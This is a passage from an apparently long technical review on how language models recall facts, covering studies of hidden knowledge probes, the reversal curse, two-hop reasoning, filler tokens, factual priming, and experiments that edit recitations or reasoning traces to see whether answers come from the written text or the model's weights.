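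On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The increase ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

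Some of these cases may be luck. The Volvo question had only four incorrect candidates, so a random ranking would have put "Volvo Buses" first one time in five. The probe also scored that answer at only 0.465 out of 1, so it ranked the correct answer first without classifying it as correct. Recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, and these models are much smaller than the ones that encoded nearly all of WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues' benchmark. The results support the view that models store more than they express, but the size of the gap depends on the model and the scoring method.

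Gekhman and colleagues' experiment also tested a vote over many direct answers, which the 2022 recitation studies lacked. Taking the most common of 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.0%, and using the probe to choose among them gave 23.7%. When the right answer was always among the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%. Repeating the direct question helped very little because some correct answers almost never came up. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context could bring out such hidden knowledge, and a recitation may supply that context.

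### Facts that a model must write before it can use them

In another set of experiments, unlike the cases so far, the model can produce the fact but can't use it without writing it out first. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what text the models had seen. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city.

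The form of the biographies affected recall. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the other half if each person had one biography with its sentences in a fixed order, and 96.6% if each person had five differently worded biographies with their sentences in random order. The training text contained every fact in both cases.

Allen-Zhu and Li next took models that could give almost every person's birth date and subject of study, and fine-tuned them to answer questions that required one further step, such as whether someone was born in an even month. They also gave each of 100 subjects of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked how two people's subjects compared. Some of the training included a hint before the answer. For example, when asked how much luckier Anya's subject is than Sabrina's, the model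 would write the hint "Communications; Music" and then the answer "-71".

The table gives percent accuracy on people whose questions were not in the training data, after fine-tuning with questions about 50,000 others.

| Task | Chance | Trained without hints | Trained with hints, answers directly | Trained with hints, writes the hint first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
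| Which birth month is later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Which subject is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

A model that recalls two subjects almost perfectly is close to guessing when it has to compare them directly, but almost always right once it has written them down. Training with the subjects written out as hints barely helps if the model can't write them out in the test. With months, which have only 12 possible values, the models eventually learned to manage without hints, but they needed tens of thousands of examples. So whether a model needs to write first depends on how hard the operation is and how much practice the model has had.

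These results closely follow the two-factor formula for recitation. In one run with fewer examples, the model wrote the right month for 91.0% of people. If it answers correctly after a right month and guesses after a wrong one, its accuracy on even months should be 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5, or 95.5%, and the actual figure was 94.2%. The content of the hint also seems to matter, because padding the answer with dots made no noticeable difference.

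Allen-Zhu and Li stress that the difficulty is with facts stored in the weights. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in its prompt was even without writing the sum down. In 2023 it could also give well-known people's birth dates 99% of the time, but when it had to compare the birth dates of two people born between 1900 and 1910 without first writing the dates down, it was right only 52.3% of the time. Writing a fact down puts it in the context, where the model can do more with it. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that larger models won't easily overcome the limitation, but their controlled experiments used models far smaller than current ones, and nobody controlled what GPT-4 had learned.

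### Reverse questions

A model that has learned a fact in one direction may be unable to give it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned models on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the prompt gave the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same with their biographies. If the name always came first in the biographies, their models almost never identified a person from the other details, even when given all six attributes.

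Models fail at reversed questions partly because of how they are trained. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), Llama, which learns to predict the next token from the preceding ones, scored 0% on one reversed task, while GLM, which learns to fill gaps in a text, scored about 80%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.

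Large models trained on ordinary text have much less trouble with reverse questions than the models in the synthetic experiments did. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Many of the facts presumably appeared in both orders in its training text, a possibility the synthetic experiments had ruled out. With thinking, the difference shrank from 9 points to 2.

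Reverse questions were also no longer harder than direct ones in multiple-choice tests. They were easier for nine of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. But the models could also get this result after learning only the original direction, because an option such as "Love and Money" gives them the name they need to recall the fact that way. They can then check whether Bobby Paterson belongs to that band without having learned to recall the band from his name. A multiple-choice score therefore shows that the fact is stored, but not that it is stored in both directions.

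If this explanation is right, writing could help in the same way as the options do, because a model can list candidates and check each in the forward direction. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 was poor at giving the sentence before a quoted one. For *Pride and Prejudice*, it succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the sentence after. But it had a related workaround for the Bible, where it could find the preceding verse by writing the quoted verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the many Bible texts on the internet that put verse numbers both before and after the verses, which lets the model go from a verse to its number and from a number to its verse.

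### Combining two facts

To answer a question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to find the spouse, known as the bridge entity, and then the spouse's birthplace. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 such chains of facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training data contained the single facts and the combined question, answered both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the procedure. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the combined questions were used as the test.

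The models recalled the single facts, and they answered the combined questions well when they could write the steps but no better than chance when they had to answer at once. The two models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could inspect gave the right city about the same probability as a random city from the test set.

One possible reason is that the two facts are stored in the wrong order across the model's layers. In a single forward pass, the model has to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the one that supplies the birthplace, or the spouse's name arrives too late for the second lookup. Writing the name out would remove this constraint. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. If order had been the only problem, the model should have answered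 about half of the questions even without this intervention, because randomly placed facts would be in the right order half of the time.

The models could, however, combine two invented facts without writing if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one, for example by naming the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language after learning that it is Python. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the first experiment that models can't reason silently. They also warn that a correct answer about real people doesn't prove that models can reason silently, because both facts may have appeared in the same training document.

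Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, attributes the problem to fine-tuning. This single-author preprint studies edited facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a real person. After ordinary fine-tuning, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stated the new fact 97–100% of the time, but correctly answered only 30% of questions that required it as an intermediate step, such as who the country's head of state is. Fine-tuning had hardly moved the internal vector for "the country she is a citizen of" towards the new country. When Shi replaced it with the vector that the model computes on reading the new country's name, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55% in one model. A method that trains the model directly to produce this vector reached 62–71% on the original questions, without any written steps.

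So at least part of the failure in fine-tuning experiments comes from how researchers add the facts, and these experiments probably exaggerate a model's need to write out facts from its ordinary training before using them. But some of that need remains. Before any editing, Shi's three models knew 86–91% of the second facts in these chains, yet they answered only 51–54% of the combined questions correctly when they had to answer directly.

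## What in the written text helps: the recalled facts or the extra computation?

When a question combines two facts, writing down the first gives the model information it needs to find the second. But writing before answering also helps models with questions that ask for only one fact. The text may contain related facts that make the answer easier to produce, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. The extra tokens may also help regardless of their content, because the network does more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer, and their experiments are the most direct attempt to separate the two effects.

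### Gains that last over a hundred attempts

The researchers tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book datasets. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected collection of difficult factual questions. EntityQuestions contains questions generated from templates, and the researchers used four of these templates, covering a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author and a person's spouse. They chose these four because each has many possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

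The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers in 100, pass@k is 2% for k = 1, 19% for k = 10, 75% for k = 50 and 100% for k = 100.

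High values of k help distinguish gains on questions the model could already answer sometimes from gains on questions it almost never could. Suppose that reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 50%. Accuracy on a single attempt rises tenfold, but pass@100 hardly changes, because a model that is right 5% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A large gain at k = 100 can come only from questions where the right answer almost never appears without reasoning.

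Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, often by more at high k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. By contrast, studies of mathematics and programming that compared a model before and after training to reason had usually found gains at low k that disappeared at high k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models produce correct answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

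"Unreachable" here means very improbable. An answer with a probability of 0.5% fails to appear in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k at large k mainly measures whether a model has any chance of success, so one lucky answer counts as much as a hundred reliable ones. The results also depend on the sampling settings. Qwen3-32B was tested with its developers' recommended settings, which restrict each choice to the most probable tokens. These tokens made up 95% of the total probability with reasoning on, but only 80% with reasoning off. Some correct answers may therefore have been impossible to sample with reasoning off, which could account for part of Qwen's large gain. Gemini-2.5-Flash is better evidence because it used the same settings in both modes and still improved.

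Guessing is another problem when a question has few plausible answers. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of training methods for reasoning, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison because repeated guesses soon cover all the options. Questions about years have nearly the same problem. A model that guesses evenly among 40 years has a 92% chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 attempts, so reasoning could raise pass@100 just by making the guesses more varied. The four EntityQuestions templates largely avoid this problem, and the gains appeared there too.

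### Complex questions did not gain more

Reasoning might have helped mainly by breaking complicated questions into steps. SimpleQA-Verified has labels for questions that need several steps or some reasoning, and Gekhman and colleagues counted a question as complex if it had either label. To compare complex and simple questions, they combined the results for all values of k into one number:

Ω = Σ_k k · (on_k − off_k) / off_k ÷ Σ_k k

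Here on_k and off_k are pass@k with reasoning on and off, and k runs from 1 to 100. Ω is the average relative improvement, weighted toward high k, with values of k above 50 carrying about three quarters of the weight.

Complex questions did not show a larger Ω than simple ones in any of the three models, and for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the 95% confidence interval for complex questions included zero. But only about a tenth of the questions need several steps, so the intervals are wide and the benefit could still differ between the two groups. The evidence that simple questions improved on their own is firmer. Since they make up most of the dataset, splitting questions into steps can't be the main source of the gain.

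### A trace with no content

To test for a computational buffer, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

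The increases of 5.6 and 9.7 points over reasoning off may not come entirely from the filler. If Google trained the model mostly with reasoning on, it might answer better in that mode even without a useful trace. The researchers therefore added a control with reasoning on and a single "Let me think." as the trace. The long filler gave a consistently higher pass@k than this control, and only that difference isolates the effect of extra computation.

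Gekhman and colleagues give the example of the question "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. It also answered 2018 after a dummy trace of similar length, but gave a wrong answer after a single "Let me think." Since the original trace contained no useful facts, the researchers suggest that the model just needed more computation.

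The example fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the model samples its answers at random. If the model had an even chance of being right under every condition, it would produce this pattern of two right and two wrong answers one time in 16. The researchers also had many questions to choose from when picking an example. The averages over whole datasets are much more convincing.

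On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler improved performance up to 2,048 tokens, apart from small fluctuations, but performance declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. Filler of any length did worse than the model's own reasoning.

The published results don't show clearly how much of the single-attempt gain from reasoning filler recovers. The filler results are for the full datasets, but the single-attempt accuracies for ordinary reasoning cover only 975 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 961 from EntityQuestions. The researchers had dropped questions for which no trace recalled any facts, or none recalled only correct ones. The dropped questions were probably harder than average, so a direct comparison could make filler look worse than it was. The finding that filler falls short comes from the pass@k curves, which are little help in estimating the share it recovers on a single attempt.

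### What filler can compute

Earlier tests of filler had found no benefit. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of dots. Accuracy did not improve on any of eight multiple-choice benchmarks and fell slightly on some. But the model's real reasoning added less than five percentage points on seven of the eight, so even filler that helped as much as reasoning would have raised accuracy only slightly on those seven.

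Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contained three items that summed to zero, with each digit added modulo 10. The model solved the task perfectly with dots between the list and the answer, but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. To learn to use the dots, it also had to be trained on written solutions whose steps did not depend on each other and so could be computed in parallel, because solutions in which later steps used earlier results were not enough.

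This requirement follows from the way filler works. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can read the results through attention. But the model can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it as a token, which it can't do when the tokens are fixed dots. Gekhman and colleagues describe the computational buffer as a way around the depth limit of a single forward pass, but fixed filler only allows more work in parallel and doesn't lengthen the chain of computation. A real trace can also lengthen the chain, even where it states no facts. The gap between a real trace and filler of the same length therefore can't all be credited to recalled facts.

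Some recent large models benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had not been trained to write reasoning traces. The prompts had dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer, and their worked examples also contained filler. The table gives percent accuracy without filler and with one of the more effective kinds.

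| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Add two recalled facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

A typical two-fact question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Brauer and colleagues looked for these two numbers with the logit lens, a method that shows which tokens a vector from inside the network would predict if it came from the last layer. The first number tended to appear at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still detectable, but the sum was not.

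The researchers tested whether the model used this information. For 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, they took the keys and values stored at the first question's filler positions and inserted them into the second question. This raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer.

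So the two explanations, facts and computation, overlap. A model can recall facts while it processes dots, and a dummy trace removes only the facts that a reader can see. But these experiments don't show that filler makes an obscure fact easier to recall. In the sums with two facts, the models usually failed at the addition, after finding both numbers. Questions like the one about Pennington need no addition, so filler could help with them only by improving recall.

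Results for other models are mixed. Brauer and colleagues found a small gain for Qwen 3 480B on the letter task and none on addition. They also cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked facts from 18% to 34%. But *Think Fast* (2026) reports practically no overall effect of filler on frontier models that had to answer without reasoning. Repeating the question did moderately help GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models, so the content of the added tokens mattered for them. The benefit that Gekhman and colleagues measured in Gemini-2.5-Flash may therefore not extend to other models.

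### Answering from a list of recalled facts

For factual priming, Gekhman and colleagues did the reverse and kept the facts while removing the rest of the trace. The idea comes from psychology, where thinking about one concept makes related concepts easier to remember. The experiment again used Gemini-2.5-Flash and had four steps:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro extracted complete statements of fact from each trace and left out plans, isolated names and comments on the question.
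2. A filter removed facts that only repeated the question.
3. Another filter removed statements that gave away the answer. It ran once for the reference answer and once for the answer the model had given, because the two could differ.
4. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered the question again with the remaining list, either in place of its trace or, with reasoning off, as extra context in the prompt.

Each version had a control of similar length. The control for the list in the trace repeated "Let me think.", and the control for the list in the prompt repeated "There is no factual information in the context." In both versions, the facts produced a considerably higher pass@k than the control. A short list recovered most of the gain from reasoning, and on EntityQuestions the list that replaced the trace did as well as the full trace with far fewer tokens.

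The controls show that the length of the list can't explain its effect, but not that the particular facts mattered, because repeated sentences differ from a list of facts in many other ways. True facts about a different musician or a different country would have made a stronger control. In Liu and colleagues' tests on QASC, text that merely continued the question produced much of the gain, and something similar could be true here.

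Gekhman and colleagues illustrate priming with a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini-2.5-Flash had correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev only when it could list the kings first. The filter then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and left the other nine kings. With reasoning off and this shortened list in the prompt, the model again named Birendra. With the dummy text, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king. In this one comparison, the model needed something in the list to get the right answer.

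### Can the answer survive the filter?

The filter left some mentions of the answer in place. Its instructions were to delete a fact that mentioned the answer only if it stated or implied that this was the answer to the question, and to keep it if the mention came in an unrelated context. The researchers wanted to preserve cases in which a model mentions a name while recalling facts but has not yet settled on it as the answer. In a summary for Google's research blog, Gekhman and colleagues write that strict filtering removed "explicit mentions of the final target answer", but that describes a stricter filter than the one in their main experiment.

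A name in the context is much easier to produce than one the model must find in its weights. Suppose the question is which label represents a singer, and the list includes the fact that the correct label signed another artist. That fact doesn't answer the question, but it puts the label's name in the context. If the list contains no other label, the model could choose the right one without recalling anything about the singer.

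Gekhman and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which removed every fact that mentioned the answer, even in a more general or more specific form. They tested the resulting lists only with reasoning off, where the lists helped less than the ordinary ones but clearly more than the dummy text. The original benefit therefore came partly from facts that mentioned the answer and partly from other facts.

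Even with the stricter filter, the answer may have helped to produce some of the facts. The model wrote the facts while it was working on the question, and it may have found the answer before it wrote some of them. For example, after settling on a label, it might list other singers who recorded there, which would point towards the label without naming it. Keeping only the facts that came before the first mention of the answer would test this, but Gekhman and colleagues don't report doing so.

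### Priming or a memorised list?

A list of nine kings could also help in a simpler way. If the model memorised the kings in order, Birendra is the next item after the first nine names, and the question would closely resemble the one about the tenth decimal of pi.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to memorise passages, each under its own title or number, and then asked it for individual sentences. The model could recite whole passages well but gave the requested sentence exactly only 34.5% of the time, and most of these successes were first sentences. When it recited the whole passage before giving the sentence, it was right 98.5% of the time. Shuffling the sentences during training worked about as well, at 97%, so the difficulty came partly from having learned each passage in only one order.

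Their results also show that the content of a recitation matters. The model answered 26.7% of questions about a passage correctly when it was given the right title, and 59.7% when it also recited the passage first. With the title of a random passage, reciting lowered accuracy from 20.7% to 16.0%, which extra computation alone would not have done. Gekhman and colleagues similarly found fewer correct answers after traces that contained a hallucinated fact.

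The list of kings may also have helped by making the question clearer. The Malla kings ruled in the region before the Shah dynasty founded the Kingdom of Nepal, so "the tenth king" depends on where one starts counting. The nine listed names show that the count starts with the Shah dynasty. They also rule out nine wrong answers, including the one the model gave after the dummy text.

Changing the list could test these explanations. If the model relies on a memorised sequence, shuffling the names should make its answer less accurate. If related facts are enough, a paragraph about Nepalese history should help even without a list of kings. Gekhman and colleagues report neither test, so their example shows that the list helped but not how it helped.

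The EntityQuestions results are better evidence for priming. People don't usually memorise manufacturers, authors or spouses as the last item of a sequence, yet the fact lists worked very well for these questions. Some of the benefit may still come from answers that remained in the list, or from the list clarifying which person or product the question meant. "Factual priming" is a reasonable name for the rest, as long as it means only that related facts make the answer more probable. The experiments don't show how the network produces this effect.

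### Activity linked to stored facts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, looked inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for signs that writing increases recall. They first asked simple questions, such as who chairs General Motors, and identified the neurons that contributed most to each correct answer. They called these knowledge neurons and used their average activity as a measure of how strongly the model recalled the fact.

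They then combined two facts in one question, such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice, a car made by General Motors. When the models answered directly, the activity for each fact was 8–13% lower than in the simple questions. When the prompt contained examples of step-by-step reasoning, it was 1–17% higher. Telling the models to think step by step, without giving examples, had mixed effects.

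Wang and colleagues also amplified the neurons for both facts in questions that the models had answered wrongly without written reasoning, which corrected 31–38% of the answers. Amplifying the same number of random neurons corrected 1–18%. Switching off the knowledge neurons made 64–92% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 4–26% for random neurons. The knowledge neurons evidently matter for the answers, although random neurons also had a sizeable effect in one of the models.

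This is weaker evidence for priming than it may seem. When a model reasons step by step on these questions, it writes down the same facts whose neurons the researchers measured, so we should expect some extra activity. Priming would mean that writing one fact makes a different fact easier to recall. The study also used only two-step questions, whereas most of the gains that Gekhman and colleagues found were on one-step questions.

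### Better recall without better-looking reasoning

In a training experiment by Ma and Hewitt, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 70.0%, but they saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning itself. The score, extracted recall, counts an answer as correct if a reference answer appears in the final answer that a second model picks out from the response. The lack of consistent improvement in the reasoning doesn't fit well with the idea that traces help mainly because they contain related facts, since one might then expect a model with better recall to write more such facts.

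One of their example questions is who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*. Before training, the model named Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility, then repeated another wrong name several times and gave that as its answer. After training, its whole trace was the correct answer, Rudyard Kipling. This trace contains no related facts and adds almost no computation, so training must have made the right name more probable straight after the question. On another question, which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydroelectric plant, the trained model wrote more than before. It soon named Mexico and gave the plant's full name, but then listed Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia as possibilities before returning to Mexico, placing the plant in Chiapas and answering correctly.

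The length of the traces doesn't show a simple benefit from more computation either. Before training, the average trace was 41 tokens long when the model answered a TriviaQA question correctly and 174 tokens when it didn't. The model probably wrote more because the questions were hard, so this difference doesn't mean that longer traces caused the errors. To measure the value of extra tokens, researchers have to change the length themselves, as Gekhman and colleagues did with filler, rather than compare long and short traces.

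Ma and Hewitt compared reinforcement learning with two simpler kinds of training. Training the model to imitate its own traces that had led to correct answers raised extracted recall only to 63.8%. When they trained it to give the correct answer after a short fixed phrase instead of a trace, it got about 26% right. The untrained model had scored 45.2% with its trace left empty, so the fixed-phrase training appears to have damaged its recall. The 26% result is therefore weak evidence that the model needs a trace of its own to recall facts well.

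Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right reasoning for recall is whatever retrieves the memory, even if a person can't follow it. They regard better reasoning and better-calibrated answers as two ends of a spectrum, since a model that answers sooner may have correctly estimated that it didn't need to write more. Their reward favours neither, because it reinforces any trace that ends in the right answer, whether the trace recalls useful facts, only adds computation, or states the answer at once.

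## Does the answer come from the written text or from the weights again?

Suppose a model writes that Rudyard Kipling is the author of *Plain Tales from the Hills* and then gives Kipling as its answer. It may have copied the name from the sentence it had just written, or it may have recalled the name from its weights a second time, in which case it would have answered "Kipling" even if the sentence had named someone else. The transcript looks the same either way. The formula for recitation doesn't separate these two routes, because the factor p(a | q, r) covers any answer the model gives with the recitation in its context, including one it recalls from its weights.

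### Replacing a recited fact

To test whether the answer comes from the written text or from the weights, a researcher can keep the question and change the recitation. For example, when asked for the tenth decimal of pi, the model writes 3.14159 26535. The researcher changes the last digit to 7, and the model then answers with the altered string in its context. In general, if r contains the answer a, and r′ is the same passage with a false answer a′ in its place, the test compares p(a′ | q, r′) with p(a′ | q, r). A larger increase in the probability of a′ means that the model follows the text more closely.

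If the model now answers 7, it must have taken the digit from the text, because its weights would be very unlikely to produce a 7 there. The text can therefore determine the answer. But this doesn't prove that the original answer depended on the text, since the model could get 5 from either the text or its weights when the string is correct.

If the model still answers 5, the weights are the obvious source, but not the only possible one. The recitation may state the fact twice, or state other facts that imply it, and the researcher may have changed only one of these statements. If the model can keep writing, it may also correct the error and then read the corrected text. Or it may have miscounted, since the eighth decimal of pi is also 5. An answer that is neither the original digit nor the edited one, such as 3, would show that the edit affected the model, but not how.

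Deleting the recitation is easier than altering it, but less informative. Deletion removes the recalled facts and the extra computation together, and the model may recall a deleted fact from its weights even if it would normally have read it from the text.

### When the recitation contained the answer

Sun and colleagues published figures that seem relevant to this question, although they altered nothing. For 1,024 TriviaQA questions, they checked whether each of UL2's recitations contained the correct answer and whether UL2 then answered correctly. The table gives the results as percentages of all attempts.

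| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation contains the correct answer | 33.60 | 7.87 |
| Recitation does not contain it | 12.10 | 46.44 |

When the recitation contained the correct answer, UL2 was right in 81% of attempts [33.60 / (33.60 + 7.87)]. When it didn't, UL2 was right in 21% [12.10 / (12.10 + 46.44)]. About a quarter of UL2's correct answers followed a recitation without the answer [12.10 / (33.60 + 12.10)]. The corresponding figures for OPT are similar, at 75%, 21% and 29%.

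The check looked for the exact answer string, so it counted a passage as lacking the answer even if the passage gave it in other words or contained clues from which UL2 could infer it. Some of the quarter of correct answers that followed such passages may therefore have come from the text rather than the weights. A short answer such as "France" can also appear by chance in a passage that doesn't help answer the question. For both reasons, the difference between 21% and 81% accuracy doesn't establish that reciting the answer raised accuracy by that much.

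Question difficulty is a bigger problem. If UL2 knows a subject well, it is more likely both to recite the answer and to answer correctly without reading anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the questions are easy, and that on these the model recites the answer 80% of the time and answers correctly 85% of the time, with no connection between the two. On the hard half, both figures are 5%. The model would then be right in 80% of attempts with the answer in the recitation and 19% without it, almost the same as UL2, even though the recitation had no influence.

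Sun and colleagues sampled 20 recitations for every question, so they could control for question difficulty with data they already have by comparing recitations for the same question that do and don't contain the answer. This still wouldn't isolate the effect of the answer, because a passage that contains it probably also contains more relevant facts.

### Early edits to written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues, whose test with dots found no benefit from filler, also edited their model's written reasoning in two ways. In one, they cut the text off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In the other, a second language model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there and then answered.

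The effect varied widely between benchmarks. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, cutting the text short changed the answer in roughly 44% of cases, averaged over the cutting points, and adding a mistake changed it in 52%. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the figures were 2% and 7%. The model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right with or without written reasoning, so it hardly needed the text. On AQuA, reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%.

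This suggests that a model relies on its text when it can't answer well without it, an explanation Lanham and colleagues also consider. But accuracy gains are a poor guide to how much the answer depends on the text. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, written reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, yet a mistake in the text changed about 31% of the answers.

In one AQuA problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had counted only answers that matched a particular false value.

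The model could continue writing, so it may also have corrected some mistakes before they affected its answer. About a fifth of the edits may not have contained a plausible mistake at all. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that prevents such corrections by corrupting one step and removing all the later ones. But it uses tasks such as bracket matching and arithmetic, so most of the corrupted steps are not recalled facts.

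### False answers in the traces of reasoning models

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, came closer to the substitution test. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another benchmark of multi-step questions, and supplied paragraphs that contained the answer along with others that didn't. Wherever a trace stated the correct answer, they replaced that answer with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, then ended the trace and had the model answer.

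Depending on the model, 40–64% of the previously correct answers became wrong. In 28–42% of the edited cases, the model gave the inserted title, even though the paragraphs with the correct answer were still in its context. These models evidently copied many of their answers from the trace. The test may understate how often they did so, because it is easy to reject a title of the wrong kind, such as a film title in reply to a question about a city.

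However, the models were given documents, so this was not a closed-book test. When an answer stayed correct, it could have come from the documents, the rest of the trace or the weights. Without documents, a model might follow the false text more often because it would have fewer other sources for the answer. But many closed-book questions are about well-known facts, and for those the weights may have a stronger influence on the answer.

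Li and colleagues also tested where in the trace the useful information was. For two of the Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line gave accuracy within two points of keeping the full trace. Removing only the last line lowered accuracy by 3–9 points. The last line usually states the conclusion, so a model that reaches the end of its trace mostly needs to copy it. The recited facts may have influenced the model earlier, when it wrote the conclusion, but it could again have used either the text or its weights to do so.

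### Removal and conflict give different results

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer throughout the documents' supporting paragraphs with a false one of the same type, such as a different birthplace for Jimmy Fallon. Each model wrote one trace from the original documents and another from the edited ones. The researchers then paired each trace with the other version of the documents and recorded whether the model's answer matched the trace or the documents.

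They compared two ways of getting the answer. In continuation, the model answers straight after its own trace, as reasoning models normally do. In a separate call, a new request contains the trace as part of the user's message, followed by the documents. The table gives results for HotpotQA. The gain from the trace is how many points it raised accuracy when it agreed with the documents.

| Model | Gain from the trace, continuation | Gain, separate call | Follows the documents in a conflict, continuation | Follows the documents, separate call |
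|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |

When the trace conflicted with the current documents in the continuation set-up, GPT-OSS-20B followed the documents in only about a quarter of cases and usually repeated the trace's outdated conclusion. Judging by the gains alone, its dependence on the trace looks slight and equal in both set-ups, because the model could find the answer again in the documents when the trace was deleted.

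The same reasoning applies to closed-book questions, with the weights in place of the documents. If a model gives the same answer after a researcher deletes its recitation, it can produce that answer from its weights, but it may still have used the recitation when it was present.

The weights also seemed to have some influence. Models followed an outdated trace more often when it contained the original, true answer than when it contained the edited one. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may have known the true answer, but note that some edited documents may still have implied it. In continuation, the models followed the trace in most conflicts, whichever answer it contained.

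### A written cue against a trained answer

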